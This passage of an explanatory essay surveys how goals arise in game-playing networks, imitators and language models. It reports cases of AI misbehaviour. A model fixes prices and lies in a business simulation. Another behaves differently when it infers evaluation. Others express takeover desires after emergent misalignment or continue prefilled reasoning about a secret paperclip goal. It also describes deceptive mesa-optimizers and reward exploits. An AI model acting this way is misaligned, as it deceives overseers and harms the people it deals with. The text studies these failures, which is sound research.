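A correlation of this kind could be a coincidence, so Sandmann and colleagues tested it by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a network's activations while it runs. They calculated which pattern would most increase a given preference, averaging over 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games. They then added or subtracted that pattern at different layers.

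The best setting was at layer 13 and reduced the weight on limiting the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had missed before, but failed 129 it had previously solved. It also solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting. Steering in random directions had a much smaller effect.

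This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but it may not be the whole explanation. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore lost answers. Puzzles reward sacrifices more often than ordinary games do, so a push toward bold moves would help with many of them whatever caused the failures. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety concepts were just proxies for captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves. There was some overlap, but three of the four concepts steered the network better than the overlap would predict. Exactly how the network implements the preference is still unknown.

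The value output is another sign that the network has the information it needs. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's own choice. Before either move, however, it gives an average chance of winning of only 21.6%, and a draw is the most likely result. The chance rises to 75.6% once the correct move is on the board. So the value output has not yet recognized the win when the policy chooses the wrong move. One programmed step of search, comparing the positions after each move, would usually have put the correct move ahead.

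### What training would have asked for

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the search that Leela's policy learns to predict favored quiet moves in these positions, which could explain the wrong answers. They ran the search from the original training procedure on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the next-to-last layer matched the search's distribution of visits better than the final output did.

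This directly measures a gap between what the network would have been trained to do in these positions and what it learned. The measurement was possible because Leela's training target is a procedure that anyone can run on a new position. These positions probably never came up in training, so the network had to generalize, and a habit of safe play that usually works carried over to cases where safe play loses the win.

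It is harder to say whether the network's *goal* failed. The network could still compute the solution, unlike a program that merely bumps into walls. But safe play usually helps a player win, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the network would give up a win just to play safely. It looks more as if the network learned two ways of choosing moves and the wrong one prevailed than as if it learned a rival objective.

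When Leela runs with its programmed search, the search corrects most of these mistakes. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move, using either the final layer's policy or that of the layer before it:

| Search budget (positions) | Final layer | Next-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
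| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The 0% follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles. The other rows show that the last layer makes more search necessary to find the right move. Removing that layer would still make the network play worse overall. On the puzzles that the full network solved, the next-to-last layer's first choice was right only 76.7% of the time, and the last layer added almost 600 points to the tournament rating. Search can recover the right move here because the value output rates the position correctly as soon as the search reaches it. Search helped KataGo much less against ring attacks because its value estimate was wrong in those positions.

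### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have decoded longer plans from networks trained on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make a level impossible to solve, so planning helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a programmed search or model of how boxes move. Its network is recurrent, meaning it runs its activations through the same layers repeatedly, here three times before each step.

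The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which a box would next leave it, if any, and the direction from which the character would next enter it. The simplest probes used only the activations at that square and had 160 adjustable numbers, so they had little capacity to work out a plan themselves. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

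Bush and colleagues could then watch the agent form a plan. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the agent first planned a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through the network, the probes' predictions of its later behavior improved.

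To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added patterns from the probes to the agent's activations, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. At the network's last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the character's own path and 80.6% for a box's path, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random patterns of similar size. Changing a box's path was less reliable at the earlier layers, with success rates of 56.2% and 72.7%.

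Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out the algorithm that a recurrent network uses to play Sokoban. The network stores future moves in particular groups of activations, which the researchers call path channels. Small sets of weights connect these channels and extend a path one square at a time by encoding how each action changes a position on the grid. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so the network can switch to another route.

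This is the clearest case so far of a learned procedure that resembles a search. Vendrov claims that reusing one procedure favors search only in networks that loop. These networks loop, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that doesn't, so looping may help without being necessary.

Even in this work, the researchers read and changed the agent's route but not its purpose. In every successful intervention, the agent still pushed all the boxes onto targets. Its input marks the target squares and its plans extend backward from them, so someone examining the network can see where the destination enters the calculation. But the researchers did not find a standard for ranking finished plans that someone could edit to make the agent collect boxes in a corner instead.

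### Concepts, forecasts and the missing objective

Earlier work on AlphaZero looked for concepts that people already use. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* trained simple probes to recover concepts such as king safety and threats from the network's activations, taking the correct values from the terms written into Stockfish 8. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes the result as evidence of concepts that match human knowledge. It adds that Lisa Schut and colleagues later found concepts specific to the machine that people could learn from it.

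Finding a concept in a network doesn't show what the network's objective is, though, because a network that represents king safety could use it to protect its king, to expose its king, or to predict that a beginner will overlook a danger to the king. In Maia-2, for example, probes detect chess concepts about equally well whether the network plays like a beginner or a master.

*Tracing the Thought* replaces parts of a Leela network with an approximation built from thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People don't start with a list of concepts, but look at the squares where each feature is active and try to name it. Some names are simple, such as "opponent's knight", and others describe tactics, such as a check by the opponent that will lose the player a queen or rook.

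Two of the features resemble a score. One tends to be active across the whole board when the network's predicted result is above 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the other when it is below −0.8. The first was right in 89.9% of the cases where it was active, but it was active in only 41.6% of the cases where it should have been. Both features track a forecast of winning, which Leela's value output already gives directly. Neither feature shows that the policy uses this forecast to choose moves, and the CoinRun agent ran straight past the place that its value network rated highest.

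Other evidence in the same study suggests that the network processes each candidate move largely separately. The researchers listed the 100 features that most affected each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two lists overlapped by only 7% (shared features divided by all features on either list). A common scoring system could still exist where the features come together, but nobody has found one there.

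The method can explain a single mistake in detail. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers switched off the feature that marks White's pawn on g2, far from the checkmate, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. They attribute the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defense, which is close to what Sandmann and colleagues found in another Leela network. The researchers also copied the feature that signals protection by an enemy rook onto the square where the queen would land. The checkmate's probability then fell to 9.3%, as expected if the network treated that square as defended.

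Researchers have decoded individual future moves, whole plans, concepts, preferences and forecasts of the result from game-playing networks. They have not located an explicit objective in any of these networks, meaning a part that represents what counts as good and that the rest of the network uses to choose moves. Leela's policy network therefore has one feature of a mesa-optimizer, some internal look-ahead, but no one has shown that it has the other, an explicit objective. The objective may be spread through the weights in a way that current tools miss, or there may be no separate objective, and the experiments so far are compatible with both possibilities.

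### The labor of reading a network

A programmer can read the weight for king safety straight from a written evaluation formula. Measuring a comparable preference in Leela took far more work. Sandmann and colleagues sampled 10,000 positions, scored every legal move with an old version of Stockfish, and calculated a steering pattern for each concept at each layer.

The main difficulty is knowing what to look for and what the results mean. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since all the main experiments would take two or three days on one workstation. In *Tracing the Thought*, three chess players rated features from 1 to 5 for how consistently each one responded to the same thing. Features from the paper's two kinds of replacement layer averaged 4.15 and 3.73, against 2.05 for the network's individual units. Some features still made no sense to anyone, however, and language models could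 not label them reliably.

Even when researchers successfully interpret a network, they have less control over it than over a hand-coded formula. Anyone can calculate in advance how doubling a weight in the formula will affect a given position. To find a useful steering strength for a network, Sandmann and colleagues tried twelve values at each layer and counted how many puzzles the network then solved.

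## Goals learned by imitating people

Developers train an imitator on records of what people did in many situations, without writing a scoring formula or a reward. Training lowers the average loss, which is usually −log P(the action the person took).

Suppose that in one chess position, 60% of players with a certain rating correctly retreat their queen, and 40% grab a pawn and lose the queen. A network trained to imitate these players has an average loss of 0.67 if it gives the two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%. A network that gives the retreat 90% plays the position better, but its average loss is 0.98, so training would push it toward losing the queen more often. Because the loss formula has no term for winning, an imitator plays to win only as far as the people in its data did. Anyone who wants to know its goal therefore has to study those people.

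### Small errors in long tasks

A low error rate on recorded examples doesn't guarantee good behavior over a long task. A network that copies a careful driver sees many examples from the middle of the lane and hardly any from the edge of a ditch. If it drifts toward the ditch, its predictions may be poor, and the next error can take it further off the road. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because a wrong forecast doesn't change the weather they have to predict next.

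Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study how to keep an imitator close to its demonstrator in spite of this. They start from Ross and Bagnell's result that if an imitator has a chance ε of erring at each step in situations the demonstrator would reach, it may make up to T²ε errors in a task of T steps. With 100 steps and an ε of one in a thousand, the imitator has about a 10% chance of erring at some point. If it never recovers, it errs at every later step, about 50 on average, so the expected number of errors is roughly 5, within the bound of 10. An imitator that recovered from every error at once would make only Tε errors on average, or 0.1. Ross and Bagnell found a training method that achieves this Tε rate in environments where recovery is more or less possible.

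Earlier theory also assumed that the learner could start again after each attempt, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption. Their imitator keeps learning while it works, and it asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure. It begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight for how plausible it is. At every step:

1. It updates the weights using the actions the demonstrator has chosen so far, and keeps the most plausible models.
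2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of those models gives.
3. It acts with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it hands the decision to the demonstrator.

Suppose two models remain plausible. One predicts that the demonstrator turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the other predicts 40% and 60%. The imitator turns left 40% of the time, turns right 30% of the time, and asks the remaining 30% of the time. If any plausible model rules an action out, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

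Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking shrinks toward zero and that, with high probability, the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's. They also prove that an event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This holds even if nobody lists the dangers in advance, so if the demonstrator would almost never start a fire, the imitator is also unlikely to start one.

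They tried the method on a simulated travel agency, in which an imitator takes over restaurant recommendations from an employee. Three clients each want a certain mix of features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, and quit once it becomes clear that they are getting a different mix. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the employee. About three-eighths of the 32,768 time steps brought a request, and the imitator asked for help with about 4% of these requests, or 487 on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

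The formal guarantees are much looser than this result. The theorem about asking bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking over all time. For the travel agency, that bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if every model starts with the same weight, so in practice the theorem guarantees only that questions eventually become rare. The limit on unlikely events also tightens slowly, falling by far less than a factor of a thousand when a disaster becomes a thousand times less likely under the demonstrator.

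The proofs also require the true demonstrator to be on the list of models, but Cohen and colleagues concede that a computer model will never match a real person exactly. The designers need a rough idea of how plausible the true model is before they start, so they know how many models to keep. The guarantee covers only disasters that the demonstrator would have avoided.

### Chess players copied by rating

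Researchers can measure how well the Maia chess networks imitate people by checking their moves against millions of human ones. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes the original nine networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one band of 100 rating points, from the 1100s to the 1900s. At their best, the networks listed in the paper matched between 50.8% and 52.9% of human moves. Stockfish matched 33% to 41%, depending on how far ahead it could search, and Leela at various stages of training matched at most 46%.

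These tests show that weakening an engine doesn't make it play like a weak human player. Websites often create easier opponents by limiting how far Stockfish can look ahead. But the limited versions still matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, and the strongest version of Stockfish was the best at predicting even fairly weak players' moves. Each Maia network did best on players close to its own rating band. A limited Stockfish still chooses moves to win, but looks less far ahead, whereas Maia is trained to predict the moves that weak players choose.

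Maia copies mistakes too. It predicted human moves better than Leela did at almost every level of move quality, including blunders. But the blunders an imitator copies depend on the information it receives. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical networks, only one of which received information about the players' clocks. People with less than 5% of their starting time left blundered on 11.6% of moves. In the same positions, the network with clock information blundered on 11.4% of moves, and the other on 9.5%. When the researchers kept those positions but changed the first network's clock input to show plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%.

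The network without a clock had learned an average of relaxed and hurried play, so it was slightly too weak when players had plenty of time and too strong when they were rushed. Its builders caused this unintentionally by leaving time pressure, a cause of human error, out of the input.

How well a program plays also depends on how it uses the probabilities. In the example with the queen, 40% of players lose it, but a program that always plays the most likely move never does. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they copy when they stick closely to their top choices, because individual players' mistakes average out. But the strongest Maia falls hundreds of Elo points short of the 1900-rated players it imitates, probably because those players calculate ahead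 and it doesn't.

The records may also come from the wrong demonstrators. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found that between 76% and 98% of the data from Lichess players rated above 3000 came from accounts that the site labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules. An imitator trained on the unfiltered games would have learned much of its "human" play from engines. Its builders could not have detected this from the loss, since the network could have predicted the eng­ine moves well.

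### Adding search to an imitator

If strong players look ahead, adding a programmed search to Maia should make it both stronger and more human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even a small Monte Carlo tree search lowered the match with human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues got better results by adjusting the constant c, which sets how much the search favors moves that the network already considers likely. With a large c, the search stays close to human habits. With a small c, it follows its own estimates of who will win. (In effect, c sets the size of a KL penalty, a charge for straying from the human policy.) The table gives the share of human moves each network matched when the search could look at 50 positions:

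| Setting | Maia 1100, predicting players in the 1100s | Maia 1900, predicting players in the 1900s |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| c = 10 | 51.2% | 53.6% |
| c = 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% |
| c = 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% |
| c = 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4% | 52.4% |

A little search improves both networks, especially the one that imitates stronger players. In chess and Go, with some search settings, the network beat the plain imitator in over 90% of games and also predicted human moves better. Search also adds a goal that the imitation loss doesn't contain, which is to raise the estimated chance of winning. Lowering the search parameter c gives winning more weight relative to resembling people.

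Search doesn't have to change the goal in this way. Carlson's program takes the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probabilities, has Stockfish score each one, and uses a small trained network to adjust those probabilities. The small network learns from the imitation loss, which rewards matching a person's move, so it uses Stockfish's scores only to predict that move. In blitz games by verified human players rated above 3000, the share of correctly predicted moves rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The scores helped most where Maia-3's most probable move had a tactical flaw that the person had avoided.

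### From chess players to characters

Language models are first trained with the same loss, but they predict the next piece of text instead of the next chess move. They can also imitate chess players. In a test reported by Monroe and colleagues, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-3.5 matched 53.7% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2.

Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive the players' ratings as an input, but a language model must infer from the text whom to imitate. To continue a story about a jealous colleague, it needs some model of what that colleague wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that such modeling explains much of how chat assistants behave. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many personas, which are characters with traits and goals, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Further training then selects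 and refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to.

Some of the evidence comes from behavior that developers had no apparent reason to train. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that training had rewarded that goal. More likely, the model filled in a secret that a fictional AI would have.

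Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. When researchers strengthen the activations that represent a trait such as sarcasm in human characters, the Assistant shows that trait too. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased, because features learned in the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than those learned later.

### Insecure code and a malicious character

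The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in general. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a language model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The model then expressed desires to harm people and take over the world.

The persona selection model explains this as an inference about what sort of character would write such an answer. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is probably careless or malicious, so each example makes those traits more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is helpful rather than malicious. Suppose also that a helpful programmer writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After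 one example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to 34%, and after two it reaches 96%.

If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, a helpful programmer and a malicious one would both provide it, so the example provides almost no evidence about which one is answering. Researchers have tested this by keeping the same insecure code but changing the training prompts to request it, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The resulting model did not become broadly malicious.

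Wang and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way and found a feature inside the network that is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The misaligned behavior increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they weakened it. The feature is closer to a readable goal than anything researchers have found in chess networks, though it represents a type of character and doesn't rank outcomes.

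What the training data implies about the character can therefore change an imitator's goals. This failure differs from the one in CoinRun, where two goals fit the training levels equally well. Here the examples were about programming, but the change appeared in conversations about other things. A developer who checks only whether each answer is acceptable for its own task could miss it. For example, training a model to say it doesn't know its hidden instructions keeps them secret but also implies that the Assistant lies. Marks and colleagues recommend training it to say that it can't share them instead.

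The same mechanism can improve behavior. Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AIs behaving well or badly to a model's first stage of training, and the finished assistant behaved better or worse accordingly. So a company can influence an assistant's goals by choosing which stories about AI to include in its training data, although any other stories in the data also influence them.

### How much of the assistant is a character

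Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant persona explains. One view is that the network has goals of its own and only acts out the persona. Another is that the network works like a simulation program with no goals, and any behavior that looks goal-directed comes from the characters it simulates. An intermediate possibility is that the network has learned a simple rule for switching characters.

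They illustrate the last possibility with a model that can simulate two people. Alice knows about events up to 2025, while Bob knows only about events up to 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might switch to simulating Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system as a whole would deceive its users, but someone who inspected the two characters would find that neither was lying.

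One experiment counts against the simplest version of the simulation view. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would solve a dice problem, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. A neutral simulator would have made heads and tails about equally likely, but the model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Before its assistant training, the same model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances across many versions of the test.

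So later training had changed how the network continued text outside the Assistant's voice. The network may have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to its other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the question. They also expect that much more training after the first stage could make the persona account less complete, although they had not noticed the account's predictions of behavior getting worse during 2025.

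### The case that pure imitators are safe

An AI system that only imitated people would presumably be about as dangerous as people are. Cohen and Hutter (2025) use this idea in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* to argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people extremely badly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

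Nobody has ever had total control, so no data shows what a person would do with it, and some people would probably abuse it. Much of the reassurance about imitators therefore has to come from their limited abilities, since a good copy of a person couldn't seize total control. The copy also has to stay accurate over a long run of actions, where small errors can compound.

Of the six objections Cohen and Hutter answer, the hardest to dismiss is adapted from an argument Hubinger and colleagues made about reinforcement learning. Training might produce a mesa-optimizer with a goal unrelated to imitation. If it worked out that it was in training, it could imitate people well so that training would not change its goal, then pursue that goal once people were using it. It would look exactly like an honest imitator on recorded examples.

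Cohen and Hutter reply that this hidden planner would have to model itself as acting in a world that continues after the current prediction. Imitation training doesn't encourage this, since the planner never observes its predictions affecting the outside world. They also argue that the planner would be useless to the network. Some other part has to work out what a person would do, and during training the planner only has to let that answer through. Since this takes no computation, they argue, training would tend to put the planner's weights to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and that it gets more complicated if the two parts share weights.

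An experiment by Hua and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues describe, makes the reply less reassuring for language models. The researchers trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. A network can thus learn from text to behave differently under testing, without a hidden planner. The researchers planted that description deliberately, and type hints are harmless, but ordinary training text also contains stories about AIs that behave well only while someone is watching.

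Another of the six objections is that a language model might come to treat its own output as the early chapters of a novel about an AI that conquers the world, and then continue the plot. Cohen and Hutter doubt that a model would reach this conclusion by itself, since its data really comes from people on Earth. But the paperclip answer shows that a short prompt can push a model in that direction. Their stronger reply is that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of a novelist would produce a plan that works only in the novel.

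That reply depends on the imitator being no more capable than the people it copies. It also applies only to pure imitators, which today's chat assistants are not. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learners tied to a purely predictive base model.

### Predicting people and being one

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the assumption about ability in the essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that predicting people is harder than being one. To predict a sentence, a network has to infer who is writing and what they know, and it has to do this for millions of writers, while each writer only has to be themselves. Some text also records things the writer looked up or measured. To predict the results in a scientific paper, a network would have to work out how the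 experiment went, while the scientist could run it and write down the answer. Better predictions keep lowering the loss, so training continues to reward improvement past the human level.

Maia-2 is some evidence that a predictor can have more ability than the person it imitates, since even at its beginner setting it computes most of what it needs to find better moves. But it still gives away its queen when a beginner would, and nothing suggests that it pursues some other aim when it does. If an imitator has more ability than it shows, the risk is that later training or a clever prompt could bring it out.

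Yudkowsky has also argued that if an imitator can simulate a person making plans, the ability to plan must exist somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter accept that much but deny that it makes the imitator dangerous. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of their effects. When a network simulates someone planning to build computers, the routine gets that person's goal and options, and it returns the emails that the person would send. Nothing gives it the goal of controlling the machine it runs on. (If an assistant can actually send emails, its simulated plans do get carried out, but they are still the plans a person would make.)

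### Two sources of impressive behavior

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, agrees that imitation is relatively safe but doubts that it can produce superintelligence. Actions chosen at random would almost never build a successful company or found a new science. An AI that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions, and Byrnes sees only two that work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that would bring about the future it prefers. The other is copying what skilled people do.

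Byrnes thinks an AI that searches for whatever maximizes an objective is ruthless by default, while one that imitates people is not. The search will use any means that nobody has ruled out. "It's good if the human is happy" could lead it to drug the person, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Programmers would have to do something special to prevent this, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows what. An imitator picks up people's ordinary restraint along with their skills.

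Past cases of specification gaming support the claim about search and reward, at least for the objectives people have written so far. The claim about imitation needs a qualification, because emergent misalignment shows that an imitator can also pick up a malicious character. It can be hard to tell whether a behavior came from imitation or from reward training. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. It may have been copying ruthless businesspeople, or its reward training may have taught it to do whatever worked.

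Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless however it arises. He argues that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people have already worked out, and someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that can. If developers do find a way to take language models far beyond human data, he thinks it will be by adding consequentialism.

This argument depends on how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. In his essay *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes puts the share at 99% and gives a partly made-up example of a difficult proof. An untrained network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of writing the proof. Imitation, in the form of learning to predict text, raises the probability to 0.1%. Training on people's preferences raises it to 1%, and training on rewards for correct answers raises it to 30%. If each tenfold increase counts equally,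 imitation provides 95% of the improvement.

That way of counting favors imitation, because most of the improvement comes from learning to write sensible text. Someone who needs the proof will care more about the step from 0.1% to 30%. The figures would also differ for a problem no person had solved. If imitation raised the probability only to 10⁻²⁰ and rewards raised it to 10%, rewards would account for 39% of the improvement by the same measure. Byrnes says the estimate might stop being true if reward training grows enough, and that people should then worry more about deception.

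### The proofs of autumn 2026

Later that year, AI systems produced mathematics they could not have copied. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to many optimization problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

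Developers also trained these systems on rewards, so the result doesn't show what imitation can do by itself. Such training works well for mathematics because a program can often check whether an answer or a proof is correct. But the result makes it hard to keep both of Byrnes's claims about language models, that 99% of their ability comes from imitation and that imitation can't go well beyond human data. If the second claim is true, rewards must now supply much more than 1% of that ability.

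Byrnes could answer that one new construction does not count as "far beyond". In the discussion under the February essay, Byrnes proposed a harder test: seal millions of language models in a box with a virtual world, wait the equivalent of thousands of years, and see whether they have produced new sciences and technologies, as humanity did. Byrnes thinks today's kind of language model could not. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up, so they would have to choose by what works, which would reintroduce consequentialism.

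A commenter objected that this describes poor imitation, because people invent things and a perfect imitator would too. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate someone before or after a month of studying a new subject, but can't imitate the learning itself, at least not in a way that carries over to unfamiliar subjects. The commenter also pointed out that human inventors are consequentialists but have social instincts that restrain them. If a model could learn both traits from people, it might invent things without being ruthless.

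OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a small step toward the sealed box. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or roughly a century of combined work if they all ran the whole time. Whether they did it without outside help is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

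A more direct way to separate the effects of imitation and reward would be to test the model from before its reward training on the same open problems, with many thousands of tries at each. If it found a new construction even once, imitation would have been enough to produce the idea, and reward training would only have made it more likely. If it never did, that would suggest the idea came from reward training, though imitation alone might still produce it too rarely for the test to detect.

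## Imitation followed by reward training

Developers train most chat assistants and AI agents by combining imitation with reward. They first train a network to predict text, then train it further on examples of good answers. Next, the network attempts many questions and tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be another network trained to predict which answers people prefer, or a program that checks something definite, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers call training with this second kind of grader reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

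Graders make mistakes, and training on a flawed score invites specification gaming. Developers therefore often subtract a charge for moving away from the imitator. An answer y then earns

reward of y − β × log(new probability of y / imitator's probability of y)

Averaged over the network's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator, which is why people call the charge a KL penalty. The number β sets its price. A network that always gives an answer the imitator would give half the time pays 0.7β. If the imitator would give that answer one time in a million, the network pays 13.8β. (Some developers leave the charge out when they train models to reason. ByteDance's DAPO recipe of 2025 is one example.)

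### The price of an exploit

The best trade-off between reward and charge has a simple form:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution, p*, is the best trade-off because, for any distribution p, the average reward minus the penalty equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*.

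Suppose an imitator gives a good answer with probability 0.999, and the grader scores it 1. The imitator produces an exploit, a worthless answer that the grader wrongly scores 10, with probability 0.001. If β is 1, the good answer's weight is 0.999 × e¹, or 2.7, and the exploit's is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or 22.0. The exploit's share is 22.0 out of 24.7, about 89%. If β is 5, the weights are 1.22 and 0.0074, and the exploit's share is about 0.6%.

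| β | Exploit's odds multiply by | Exploit's new probability | Average score from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0.6% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 90 | 8.3% | 1.74 |
| 1.3 | 1,015 | 50% | 5.54 |
| 1 | 8,103 | 89% | 9.01 |

The exploit takes over quite suddenly once exp(9/β) exceeds its starting odds of 999 to 1 against. Rarity offers limited protection because the β at which an exploit takes over depends on the logarithm of its rarity. An exploit that starts at one in a million, a thousand times rarer, still takes over when β falls below about 0.65.

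A high β also limits improvement. If the imitator gives good answers (reward 1) and mediocre ones (reward 0) equally often, training with β = 1 raises the share of good answers to 73%, but training with β = 5 raises it only to 55%. A developer can't choose β by watching the grader's average score either, because that score climbs fastest just as the model shifts to the exploit. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Leo Gao and others that compared a "real" reward with a simpler stand-in used for training. As training moved the model further from its starting point, the real reward rose and then fell.

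Nobody can list every possible answer, so real training only approximates the formula, using samples. An exploit with a probability of one in a billion may never appear in those samples, in which case training can't reinforce it.

### Human play as an anchor

Game programs can apply the same formula while choosing a move. In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found settings at which a search kept close to human play both beat the plain imitator and predicted human moves better. They also tried Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command European powers. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so choosing a good move depends on guessing what the other six will do.

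Their method gives each move a probability proportional to

human probability × exp(estimated value / λ)

Here λ has the same function as β, and an estimate of the player's final score replaces the grader's reward. The program repeats this calculation many times for all the players, because each player's best choice depends on the other players' choices.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people in some position support their ally 90% of the time and betray them 10% of the time, and that the program estimates the value of support at 0.30 and of betrayal at 0.36. It then betrays the ally 17% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 98% of the time with λ = 0.01. In the version of Diplomacy without messages between players, the method predicted human moves as accurately as the plain imitator and played substantially better.

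Meta's Cicero (2022) combined this kind of planning with a language model that negotiates with the other players in writing. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Diplodocus, which plays the version of the game without messages, used the human anchor during reinforcement learning as well as planning. Two versions entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, and both had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

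In the chess experiments, giving winning too much weight had the drawback of making the program play less like a human. In Diplomacy, playing like a human is part of playing well, because a player needs allies. A program that learns only from games against itself can settle on conventions that no human ally would expect.

These programs also keep the human policy and the estimated value separate until they choose an action, so a programmer who thinks a program plays too treacherously can raise λ before the next game. Reward training combines the two in a single set of weights, so changing β afterward means training the model again.

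### An anchor that isn't sure

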